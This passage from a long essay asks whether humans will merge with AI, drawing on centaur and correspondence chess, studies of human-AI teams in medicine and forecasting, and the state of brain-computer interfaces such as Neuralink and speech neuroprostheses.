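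The dependence is also mostly one-sided. A student who loses access to ChatGPT may fail an exam, while ChatGPT works just as well without that student. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that even if a chatbot only supports a user's thinking, a company that disrupts it owes the user a justification proportionate to the harm. A company can therefore wrong people by changing a tool they rely on, whether or not they have merged with it.

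Some regular users describe themselves as part machine. In *Feeling Guilty Being a c(ai)borg*, Aal, Aal and colleagues (2025) reflect on a year of using AI in their own work and call a human augmented by AI a "c(ai)borg". Yet one of them felt guilty about delegating tasks he used to do himself. People do not usually feel guilty about relying on their own memory, so his guilt suggests he still saw the AI's work as not his own.

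Company ownership does not rule out a merger, since companies also make brain implants. But the company's aims help determine what the assistant contributes, and they may conflict with the user's. An assistant that ran on its owner's computer, adapted to them over many years, and could change only with their consent would be a much better candidate. Even then, the two would have to reach decisions together, which doesn't happen when someone copies an answer to a fraction problem.

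## Does a person still add anything to a capable machine?

For competition to push people to merge with AI, a merged mind has to outperform an AI of the same generation working alone. Otherwise the companies and armies that leave people out will win, and merging will not stop anyone from falling behind.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes augmentation from synergy. A human-AI team achieves augmentation if it does better than the person would alone, and synergy if it does better than either the person or the machine would alone. The team needs only augmentation to beat a rival who has no machine, but it needs synergy to beat one who relies entirely on machines.

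The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that synergy will last. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he predicts that humans and AI will not merge "by default". He points out that people have never merged with their tools, although surgeons could already implant swords and guns in people's arms. He thinks a calculator in the head would not be much better than one in the hand, and that going further would mean rewiring every part of the brain, until it was unclear in what sense the brain was still the person's own.

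Alexander also thinks a combined human and AI would soon be worse than an AI alone, because that is what happened in chess. For about ten years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs playing alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander accepts that there might be a similar ten-year period in which cyborgs outperform both people and AI, but expects it to be over by the time merging is possible. A few "eccentric rich people" might merge later, after AIs had solved the technical problems, and would end up slightly less far behind the AIs than everyone else.

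### How long did the window last in chess?

Kasparov invented team chess and drew the first match 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in 1998. Entrants in eight online "freestyle" tournaments, held from 2005 to 2008, could use any programs they liked. Two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won the first tournament against a field that included grandmasters.

Even then, the teams' advantage was less clear than Alexander suggests. The computer-chess expert Kenneth Regan used a later program, Stockfish 4, to grade 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments and almost as many by programs alone. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he reports that teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often their moves matched Stockfish's, but did slightly worse than the programs on the average size of their errors.

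In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen explained that a person could help chess programs by noticing where two of them disagreed and having both search further, steering the search towards promising moves, managing the clock, or preparing a trap in the opening. All of this takes time, so people stopped being useful in fast games first. By 2013, they had long been useless in games lasting a minute or less. Some players thought they no longer helped in ninety-minute games either, though they still did at a day per move. A program won a major freestyle tournament in 2017, and the best human-machine team came third. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a program had by then taken over even the task of choosing between programs.

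A person should have the best chance of helping in correspondence chess, where players may use computers and think about a move for days. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes one of his earlier games in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. The engines of the time recommended castling, which led to an endgame where he would be a pawn up but could not win. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning endgame, too far ahead for the engines to calculate. In 2023 he wrote that people could still outdo the engines in this way until about two years earlier, when engines based on neural networks took over. The main hope left was slow manoeuvring. In one game of the world final, he spent dozens of moves provoking his opponent into advancing a single pawn, but still only drew.

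Decisive games have since almost disappeared. ChessBase's *Correspondence Chess* once put draws at 80 to 85% in high-level play, and *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts them at around 98% in many tournaments. Edwards took his title with two wins. According to The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one followed an apparent clerical error and the other was against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly every game. Apart from those, the final produced one ordinary win in 120 games.

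The next final had 126 draws and ten wins (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). All ten wins came about because one player, a former world champion, had died. Ten of his opponents shared the title. In the following final, 54% of the games had finished by August, all of them drawn (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

These draws show that no team can reliably beat another, but they don't show that the person is useless. If perfect play leads to a draw, chess results can no longer show who is contributing. *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?* suggests, with low confidence, that people still help by telling engines which openings to analyse deeply, though help that never changes a result has no competitive value. The ACS research group's essay *Cyborg periods* proposes the more practical test of how someone should divide a fixed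 budget between people and AI. One participant in the discussion of the essay guesses that more hardware could now replace whatever the person adds in correspondence chess.

Alexander is right that the window closed, but by Edwards's account it lasted about 24 years in the slowest chess games, not ten. The difference matters because the argument depends on whether the window closes before a merger happens. If AI outperforms top experts by the end of 2027, a ten-year window would close in 2037, eight years before the merger that Kurzweil expects in 2045. A 24-year window would stay open until 2051. Neither figure is a forecast, since AI is now improving much faster than chess programs did and other kinds of work may not follow the same pattern. But the chess evidence alone cannot show that a merger would come too late.

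### People, machines and teams

A person and a machine together can do worse than the machine alone, even though the person could always accept the machine's answer. *Cyborg periods* explains how this can happen. If a person's ideas are worse than the machine's 99.9% of the time, most of their interventions will do harm unless they can recognise the other 0.1%. They could avoid that harm by never intervening, but then they would add nothing.

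Experiments suggest that people often intervene at the wrong moments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, it expressed every difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. On average, teams of people and AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone.

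Human-machine teams did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.27, when choosing between fixed options. They did better by 0.19 when creating something, such as a text or an image, but that gain could be due to chance because there were only 34 such results.

Which partner was better alone mattered even more. Teams beat both partners by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when it was better. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of two tasks from one research project, in which the AI was equally accurate on both. People were worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews, and their involvement lowered accuracy from the AI's 73% to 69%. They were better than the AI at identifying birds, and the team reached 90%, well above either partner alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust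 the machine. If so, as AI improves, there will be more tasks on which adding a person makes the results worse than the AI's alone.

So far, chatbots have not proved better partners than the older kinds of AI used in most of those experiments. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) collected 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. Teams of a person and an AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better partner alone by 0.35. That shortfall is not clearly worse than the 0.23 found two years earlier, since the margins of error overlap. The data may contain mistakes, because AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. But the two analyses agree, even though they share almost no studies.

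*AutoAnalysis* also found that teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This result is promising, although other features of those experiments might explain it. It also suggests that people and AI may work best together when they keep their work separate, which is a weak reason to join them more closely.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so most research on AI at work cannot show synergy even if it exists. Trials that compare the person alone, the AI alone and the two together seem especially rare in programming and scientific research. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends that a scientist and an AI reach their own judgements before they communicate, and that laboratory experiments settle some of their disagreements. This advice is sensible but still needs testing.

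Medicine has better evidence. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided group.

Better teamwork can narrow that gap. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians used an AI system that compared their diagnosis with its own and commented on where the two agreed and differed. The clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, though its lead over the teams could have been due to chance.

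*RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, in which 23 physicians worked on cases that included 371 patients with rare diseases. A case counted as a success only if every decision was right, from the first suspicion to the prognosis. The physicians had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. At the screening stage, the AI's answers led them to correct about half of their mistakes and to change only 7% of their correct answers to wrong ones. They would still have done better to adopt the AI's answers throughout.

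| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosing written cases, 70 clinicians | 75% | 90% | 82–85% |
| Rare diseases, every decision right | 0.8% | 21.3% | 10.0% |

The last row shows why augmentation can be tempting even without synergy. Physicians with the AI succeeded about twelve times as often as those without it, so any physician competing with colleagues has a strong reason to use it. But a hospital that cared only about the success rate, and was free to choose, would use the AI alone.

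Doctors may still know things that an AI misses. The 2026 revision of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 101 physicians wrote treatment plans for difficult cases, some of them with help from GPT-5.4. The help improved their plans, but many AI systems working alone still scored higher. Physicians often left out good recommendations GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4 as they had used it.

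This is the best evidence here that synergy remains possible, but it doesn't show that the second opinion has to come from a human. Wu and colleagues also found that AI models from different companies could improve one another's plans, as long as a strong model did the final review. The advantage a person brings by making different mistakes lasts only until another machine can provide the same variety for less money.

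### The nine forecasters

One small experiment seems to show that people using AI can forecast better than AI alone. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, asked people in Berkeley to predict events that others were betting on in Polymarket, an online prediction market. They worked in teams of three but gave individual forecasts. Some teams had help from one of four AI models, and the others had none.

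Ming measured error with the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all the questions. Ming multiplied it by 100, so a person who gives an event an 80% chance scores 4 if it happens and 64 if it doesn't.

| Forecaster | People | Average error |
|---|---|---|
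| Used AI to check a prior guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Had no AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| AI alone, best two models | – | 4.6 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| Prediction market | – | 3.5 |

The people who used AI to check their guesses did worse than if they had answered 50% to every question, which would have scored 25. Ming's notes suggest that they used the AI to support their own reasoning rather than to challenge it.

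The nine people at the other extreme, whom Ming calls "Cyborgs", explored what might intervene or what the market could be missing, while the AI supplied data and kept them to the well-defined parts of the question. Ming says they matched or beat the market, though their average error was slightly higher than the market's. Their average error was lower than each AI model's, but their lead over the four models as a group could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

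Nine people is a tiny sample, and it may provide less evidence than nine independent results would, because team members worked together and all nine could have come from as few as three teams. Each team answered only ten questions, drawn at random from thirty, so some teams may have had easier questions than others.

Ming also didn't assign people to these ways of working, but sorted them afterwards. The nine scored much higher than the other AI users on curiosity, intellectual humility and taking other people's perspectives. They might have done well whichever method they used, since these traits also correlated with accuracy among the people who had no AI. Knowing the results can also influence how a researcher sorts people. Ming calls the comparison descriptive and is preparing a larger replication that will, where feasible, assign the ways of working. It will also fix when each forecast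 is made relative to the market, which matters because anyone who copied the market's price could have scored about 3.5.

A separate group of 30 people used an AI that asked questions and withheld answers. In this group, 30% worked back and forth with the AI, compared with 21% of the main AI group. This suggests that design could lead more people to work this way, but users rated this AI only about 1 or 2 out of 10.

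An employer who gave everyone AI would get the average result, not the best one. The 42 people with AI had an average error of about 13.5, barely lower than that of people without it and more than twice that of the AI alone. If Ming's finding holds up, it would support merging for a minority with the right habits of mind, at least while AI is no better than the models in this experiment.

### The slowest part of the team

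A person can also slow the work down without making the machine's answers worse. If a machine drafts a contract in 1 minute and a lawyer takes 10 minutes to check it, the job takes 11 minutes. A machine ten times as fast would cut the draft to 0.1 minutes and the job to 10.1 minutes, so the firm would finish only about 9% more contracts. Even an infinitely fast machine could not bring the job below 10 minutes.

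| Arrangement | Minutes per contract | Contracts in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Original machine, lawyer checks everything | 11 | 44 |
| Machine ten times faster | 10.1 | 48 |
| Machine and lawyer both ten times faster | 1.1 | 436 |
| Fast machine, lawyer checks one contract in ten | 1.1 on average | 436 |
| Fast machine, no checking | 0.1 | 4,800 |

If the machine drafts the next contract while the lawyer checks the last one, the firm finishes 48 a day with either machine, so the faster one doesn't increase output. Real teams face this problem too. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer to complete them.

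Brain implants are supposed to help by connecting person and machine more closely. How much they could help depends on how the lawyer spends the ten minutes. Suppose two go to reading and typing and eight to thinking, which is a generous assumption for implants. A perfect link that made reading and typing instant would cut the job from 10.1 minutes to 8.1. In 8.1 minutes, the machine alone could draft 81 contracts. A higher data rate would not shorten the job further, because the lawyer would still think at the same speed.

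A faster link would not necessarily have helped the physicians in Wu and colleagues' trial either, because their difficulty was deciding which of the AI's recommendations to accept. They had the recommendations on the screen and still left good ones out. In the cases where they used the AI, they averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it, and those who sent more messages did not do better.

A larger gain would require the machine to do some of the lawyer's thinking, perhaps by delivering its conclusion as a feeling of confidence that a clause is safe. The lawyer could then approve the contract in seconds. But the lawyer is there to catch the machine's mistakes, and this confidence comes from the machine. Unless the lawyer stops to question the feeling, which brings back the delay, the machine is checking itself. A closer connection therefore moves the bottleneck from reading the machine's answer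 to deciding whether to trust it.

Speeding up the person's own thinking could remove the bottleneck, but that would probably mean replacing much of the brain or running an emulation of it faster than a living brain works. In the meantime, a much easier solution is to check less of the machine's work. As the table shows, checking one contract in ten saves as much time as making the lawyer ten times faster, without surgery. The drawback is that mistakes in the other nine get through, which may be tolerable for routine contracts but not for missile launches. Wu and colleagues describe health systems moving in this direction, from reviewing every AI recommendation to auditing the system as a whole, because reviewing every case doesn't scale and is too mentally taxing to sustain.

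### Skill is not the only reason to involve people

Unlike in chess, where everyone agrees on the goal, the right answer in most of life depends partly on what somebody wants. An AI might predict better than any doctor that a treatment will give a patient six more months of life and constant nausea, but it cannot work out from medical facts alone whether the patient would want the treatment. *Cyborg periods* argues similarly about work in general that even where a well-aligned AI has overtaken people, their preferences and feedback remain a very valuable part of the system.

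Even if an AI could predict a patient's choice perfectly, it would still need the patient's consent, because the patient has the right to make that choice. Experiments that score only accuracy will therefore rate a person's involvement as useless, or even harmful, in cases where it makes the decision legitimate.

Accountability requires someone who can answer for a mistake and had a real chance of preventing it. Wu and colleagues note that AI developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it, although the models cannot reliably flag uncertain outputs. A physician who approves hundreds of plans a day without time to read them can take the blame for errors but has little chance of preventing them. It would make more sense to hold responsible whoever chose the AI, set its limits and decided how often to audit it.

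None of these roles requires a merger. People can state their goals in ordinary language, and a patient can refuse treatment with one word. They can also set a goal once and let the machine work for hours, so their slowness delays the work much less than if they checked every step. Setting a goal once is harder when people don't know what they want until they see the options, as often happens when they design a house or write a law. They would then need to return to the decision several times, but they could do that in conversation too.

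Competition could still displace people from these roles, but merging would not prevent that, because rivals could do without a merged person as easily as an unmerged one. Laws that require a human decision could help, but they would protect people with or without implants.

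## How closely can a brain interface join a mind to a machine?

An implant that let a machine take part in a person's thinking would come closer to a merger than any chatbot. Today's implants mostly replace a damaged pathway that carries signals out of the brain, and the person still does the thinking.

### From spikes to a cursor

A neuron fires by producing an electrical pulse, or spike, that lasts about a thousandth of a second. An electrode has to be within roughly a tenth of a millimetre of a neuron to pick out that neuron's spikes. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, describes how Neuralink gets its electrodes that close. Surgeons place the N1 implant in the skull, and a robot inserts flexible threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into the brain.

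Software filters out slow changes in voltage and counts a spike whenever the remaining signal crosses a threshold. This produces a list of spike counts, one per electrode, every few hundredths of a second.

A program called a decoder turns the counts into a movement. To train it, the participant watches a cursor travel to a target and tries to make the same movement with a hand that may no longer respond. In a simple decoder,

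horizontal speed = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

where each *x* is how far one electrode's count is above or below its resting level, and each *w* is a weight learned in training. Suppose an electrode picks up 10 spikes per second at rest, 20 when the person tries to move right and 2 when they try to move left. It gets a positive weight, so extra spikes push the cursor to the right. One electrode is unreliable, but errors tend to cancel out across hundreds. A second set of weights gives the vertical speed.

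A brain interface can work with signals from a small patch of brain. The Transmitter's *single neuron recordings zoom into blurry map of human motor cortex* reports that individual neurons in the area that controls movement carry information about many parts of the body, not only the part that older maps assigned to them. Better software may also extract more information from the same electrodes. *An emerging view of neural geometry in motor cortex supports high-performance decoding* (2025) argues that most decoders make doubtful assumptions about which patterns of activity the brain can produce.

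People can learn to use these systems quickly. The first British patient to receive Neuralink's implant moved a cursor the day after surgery, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*. In 2024, Neuralink said that its first participant, Noland Arbaugh, had reached 8 bits per second on a test of clicking squares in a grid, while its engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. Devices that need no surgery do much worse. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured less than 0.5 bits per second for a headband, against about 5 to 6 for a mouse, though it used a different pointing test from Neuralink's.

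### From spikes to words

A speech decoder starts with the same spike counts, but they come from areas that control the lips, tongue, jaw and voice box. The participant tries to say sentences shown on a screen, and a neural network learns to estimate which of about 40 speech sounds they are attempting at each moment. A language model then looks for the most plausible sentence that fits those sounds:

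P(words | neural signals) ∝ P(neural signals | words) × P(words)

The first term on the right measures how well the words explain the signals, and the second measures how likely someone is to say those words. Suppose the signals favour "a cup of key" over "a cup of tea" by 3 to 2, but the language model assigns "tea" 200 times the probability of "key". The combined odds are about 133 to 1 for "tea", so "tea" appears on the screen.

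This is the nearest that current implants come to joint thinking, since neither the signals nor the language model could have produced the sentence alone. But the model only infers what the person has already decided to say. If the person wanted to say "a cup of key", perhaps as a joke, the correction would be a mistake. As systems get better at predicting ordinary sentences, their users may find it harder to say something unusual unless the signals are very clear.

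In 2023, two teams showed that this method could approach conversational speed. *A High-Performance Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Willett et al.) describes a system used by a woman with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control* (Metzger et al.) describes a system that used electrodes on the surface of the brain of a woman who had lost her speech after a stroke. With large vocabularies, both systems got about a quarter of the words wrong.

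In *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, Card and colleagues (2024) reduced the device's errors to about one word in forty. Their participant, a man with ALS, was using a 50-word vocabulary after half an hour of training. In a 2025 follow-up, they reported that he had used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and had kept a full-time job with its help.

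| Trial | Electrodes | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | 256, in the brain | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2023 | 253, on its surface | 1,024 | 78 | 25% |
| Card and colleagues, 2024 | 256, in the brain | 125,000 | 32 | 2.5% |
| Card and colleagues, 2025 | The same | 125,000 | 56 | Under 1% in formal tests |

Each row describes a single person, so nobody yet knows how well a typical patient would do. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) describes the progress so far as a move from spelling letter by letter to conversational text and natural-sounding speech. English speakers usually talk at around 160 words per minute, about twice as fast as the fastest of these systems.

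All of these systems decode attempted speech, in which the person tries to move their mouth. Decoding imagined speech is closer to what people mean by reading thoughts. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz and colleagues (2025) asked four people with paralysis to say sentences in their heads. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, the decoder got between 26% and 54% of the words wrong. It could also pick up some inner speech that participants had not been told to produce, such as numbers they were counting. The researchers therefore tested a password, "chitty chitty bang bang", that a user could think of to switch decoding on. The system recognised it more than 98% of the time.

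Even this experiment decoded words that people were silently rehearsing, not the reasoning that led to them. An implant that decodes speech well may therefore reveal very little about how its user thinks. Willett and colleagues had put half of their electrodes in part of Broca's area, which textbooks have long associated with producing language, and found almost no useful information there about what the woman was trying to say.

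### Why writing is harder than reading

A decoder can work from a small sample of neurons. If the activity of a few hundred indicates that someone is trying to say "tea", the decoder does not need to record the millions of others. But writing the idea of tea into a particular person's brain would mean producing the right activity, and nobody knows which neurons would have to fire, or in what order.

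Electrical stimulation is also imprecise. Current from an electrode spreads through the tissue and activates many neurons at once, including some whose cell bodies are far away but whose fibres pass close by. It cannot easily target one type of cell without affecting its neighbours, and too much current can damage tissue. A stimulating pulse is far larger than the spikes a nearby electrode is meant to detect, so a device that both stimulates and records has to remove the interference or briefly stop recording.

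Writing information into the brain works best where the brain normally receives simple signals from the senses. In *A Brain-Computer Interface That Evokes Tactile Sensations Improves Robotic Arm Control*, Flesher and colleagues (2021) stimulated the touch area of a paralysed man's brain whenever a robotic hand he was controlling touched an object. The sensations cut the median time he took to pick up and move objects from 20.9 to 10.2 seconds.

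Vision has been harder, though *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) now looks too harsh in calling electrode implants in the eye "altogether unsuccessful". Zheng and Meister reached that verdict because, after decades of work, every patient was still legally blind and the main companies had closed. In 2025, Holz and colleagues reported a trial of PRIMA, a light-powered chip with 378 pixels that sits under the retina. Of the 32 people with macular degeneration who completed a year, 26 could read substantially more letters on an eye chart. They see a small, blurry patch of black and white, which is valuable for someone who could no longer read but would be useless to someone with normal sight.

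Some experiments have used brain interfaces to improve memory. Hampson and colleagues (2018) recorded activity in the hippocampus, a structure needed to form memories, while people with epilepsy remembered images correctly. They then stimulated the hippocampus in patterns based on each person's recordings, and memory improved by about 35%. The stimulation helped people store images they were already looking at, but it did not supply the content of the memories.

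Scientists have written a simple memory into mice. Vetere and colleagues (2019), in *Memory formation in the absence of experience*, genetically modified mice so that light could activate particular neurons. They stimulated cells that respond to one odor together with cells that signal something unpleasant. The mice later avoided the real odor, although they had never smelled it before. The experiment shows that writing a memory is possible in principle, though this memory was far simpler than knowledge of a language such as French.

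Jiang explains that writing a skill into the brain would be harder still, because skills depend partly on the body. A pianist's skill depends on hand size, muscle strength and the way they correct mistakes by ear. Copying the pianist's brain activity into someone with different hands would not make that person play well. Stimulation might speed up practice, but the new player would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether facts and abstract ideas, which depend less on the body, would be easier to write.

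### Neuralink and its rivals

On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the FDA had allowed it to start LINK, which it called the "first pivotal trial" of an implantable BCI in the United States (also reported in Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). A pivotal trial is meant to provide the evidence a regulator needs to approve a device for sale. Silverman stresses that permission to run the trial is not approval of the implant. The announcement did not include the number of participants or a finishing date. The company said that more than 30 people had taken part in its studies.

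Those people use the implant to control computers and phones and, in one American study, robotic arms. Neuralink is testing speech separately in its VOICE trial. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* lists the trial as an early feasibility study that began in October 2025 and should finish in October 2028, with results due a year later. Videos of participants may appear long before then, but they cannot show how often the system fails.

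Paradromics, a competitor in Texas, makes a device with 421 electrodes. In 2025, surgeons placed one in a person for the first time, leaving it in for less than half an hour during an epilepsy operation. The FDA later allowed a small trial of long-term implants for speech. The company has also reported reading more than 200 bits per second from sheep. It played them sequences of tones and identified the tones from activity in the part of the brain that processes sound. This is good evidence of how much information the electrodes can record, but little evidence of how fast an animal or a person could express anything, because the sheep were not choosing what to communicate.

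China's approved implant, NEO, is much less ambitious. Its eight electrodes rest on the membrane around the brain without entering the tissue. When a user with a paralysed hand imagines grasping something, an air-powered glove closes the hand. Chinese researchers are also testing deeper implants. In 2025, a man who had lost all four limbs played chess and racing games using flexible electrodes in his brain. That year, seven Chinese government bodies called for breakthroughs in BCIs by 2027 and an internationally competitive industry by 2030.

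Altman's start-up, Merge Labs, plans to communicate with neurons using molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes in brain tissue. Ultrasound can reach deep into the brain and cover a large area, but existing scanners detect changes in blood flow, which follow neural activity by a second or more. Griggs and colleagues (2023) used ultrasound to decode which of eight directions monkeys intended to move in. Rabut and colleagues (2024) detected brain activity in a man playing a guitar, but he was already missing a piece of his skull, and surgeons had filled the gap with a plastic that ultrasound passes through easily. An intact skull weakens and distorts the sound.

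Engineered molecules could make neurons easier to detect or control with ultrasound. The brain's own cells might have to make these molecules, which would mean giving healthy people gene therapy.

| Capability | Furthest stage so far |
|---|---|
| Moving a cursor or a robotic arm | People, including daily use at home |
| Turning attempted speech into text | People, including daily use at home |
| Decoding imagined speech | People, with many errors |
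| Producing a sense of touch | People, in laboratory studies |
| Strengthening a memory as it forms | People with epilepsy, in short experiments |
| Decoding intended movements by ultrasound | Monkeys |
| Writing a new memory | Mice, for a single smell |
| Linking healthy people to AI by ultrasound | Announced |

### Is slow output the problem?

Musk is building implants for more than medical use. He argues that faster communication with machines could make people "symbiotic with AI" and so reduce the danger from it. Zheng and Meister quote him as saying that "we have a bandwidth problem" and that fingers are too slow.

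Zheng and Meister think he has put the bottleneck in the wrong place. Jiang's figure of about 10 bits per second for human choices comes from their survey, and it applies however much the senses take in. An expert typist, for example, produces two words a second, or about ten characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

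Slow fingers do not seem to explain this figure. In one kind of competition, players study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record holder studied the cube in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, without needing to move fast. Memory champions and professional video-game players reach similar rates.

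At 10 bits per second, 16 waking hours add up to 576,000 bits, or 72 kilobytes. A phone photograph is usually many times larger. But at one bit per character, 72 kilobytes is enough for about 115,000 words of English a day, the length of a long novel and more than most people have to tell a machine.

If Zheng and Meister are right, Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second even through Neuralink, so he could use a telephone instead. An implant could still help slow typists, but so could dictation. According to The New York Times (2024), 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study typed 51 words a minute on average, which is about 4 bits per second by the same calculation. They could more than double that rate by dictating.

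Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, objects that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", he told The New York Times, although he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), he and Andrew Pruszynski later argued that controlling movement occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system. These unconscious signals matter for controlling a robotic body, but much less for thinking with an AI, since nobody needs to send it the signals that keep them upright.

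The figure also depends on what counts as information. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites estimates for speech of about 39 bits per second based on its sounds and about 13 based on its words. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 for memorising binary digits to as much as 50 for recognising objects, so "ten" means between 5 and 50. That range is wide, but Musk's argument depends on a gain of thousands or millions of times, and none of these measurements suggests that such a gain is available.

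Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, accepts that decisions are slow but denies that this makes high-capacity implants pointless. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he compares an implant to a speed camera. A number plate contains only a few characters, but the camera needs a sharp picture to read them. He also imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a ball into one hoop on seeing a cat and another on seeing a dog. Each throw conveys one bit, yet the player sees the animals, feels the ball and enjoys the game. A paralysed player who merely told a robot "left" or "right" would make the same decisions but enjoy the game much less.

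Both points are sound, though he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. They are reasons to build better implants for people who have lost movement or sight, but they do not show that a healthy person, who can already see the cat and throw the ball, would think faster with one.

Jiang raises the more serious possibility that a faster stream of plans or meanings exists inside the brain without ever reaching the hands or mouth. Nobody has measured one, since all the measurements come from people using their ordinary bodies. An implant might also pick up things a person never chose to express, such as doubt, a shift of attention or a word they considered and rejected. An AI that detected its user's doubt could explain a point again before being asked. With such signals, a machine could learn about a person much faster than 10 bits per second.

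But people don't mean to communicate the words they reject, and they often prepare actions that they then cancel. If the machine waits for confirmation, communication slows to the person's speed, and if it doesn't wait, it may do things the person decided against. The extra data could make an AI a more perceptive assistant, but it would not let the person make more decisions per second.

### Would a healthy person gain anything?

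Bostrom made a different argument against implants in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought that they could help people with disabilities, but that healthy people could get most of the same benefits more cheaply and safely by looking at a screen. The retina can send the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and the brain already has a large visual system that can interpret them. A faster connection to the brain would add little unless someone also improved the parts of the brain that interpret the data.

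Zheng and Meister's estimate, made ten years later, strengthens this argument. Readers extract about 28 to 45 bits per second from a page, so the eye can already deliver hundreds of thousands of times more information than a reader uses.

The trials since 2014 fit Bostrom's view too. The people who have benefited most had lost the ability to speak or move, and the best speech implants are still slower than a healthy person talking. Zheng and Meister go further and suggest that voice commands would serve most paralysed people better, since they can still hear and speak. Angle replies that many of them want to control a robotic arm as if it were their own, rather than have a machine pour a drink into their mouth. That preference is a good reason to offer them the choice, but it also shows that much of an implant's value lies in restoring what healthy people already have.

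Bostrom's argument is weaker against devices that would change the brain's own processing. Stimulation that strengthened memory in healthy people, for example, would do something a screen cannot. Hampson and colleagues' result gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, although their participants were patients, many of whom already had poor memories. Such a device would count as enhancement without requiring a machine that thought alongside its user.

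### What a cognitive merger would need

A machine would need access to far more of the brain to think jointly with a person. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the N1 has one electrode for every 84 million neurons. Stevenson and Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, going from a thousand neurons to a million would take about 70 years, well beyond Kurzweil's date of 2045. Optical methods have already recorded about a million neurons at once in mice, but the mice had a window in the skull and neurons genetically modified to glow when active. Nobody knows how many neurons a merger would require, but it might be far fewer than all of them if engineers knew which ones to choose.

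The connection would also have to stay stable for decades in both directions. Some of the threads in Arbaugh's brain pulled out within weeks of surgery, and Neuralink had to rewrite its software to recover his lost performance. ALS News Today's *1st ALS patient to get Neuralink brain implant finds new voice* describes Bradford Smith, the company's first participant with ALS, using a tool to correct his cursor when it drifts. Smith can see his cursor drift, but if a device that wrote to the brain drifted, its user might start having slightly wrong memories or feelings with no obvious sign that anything had changed.

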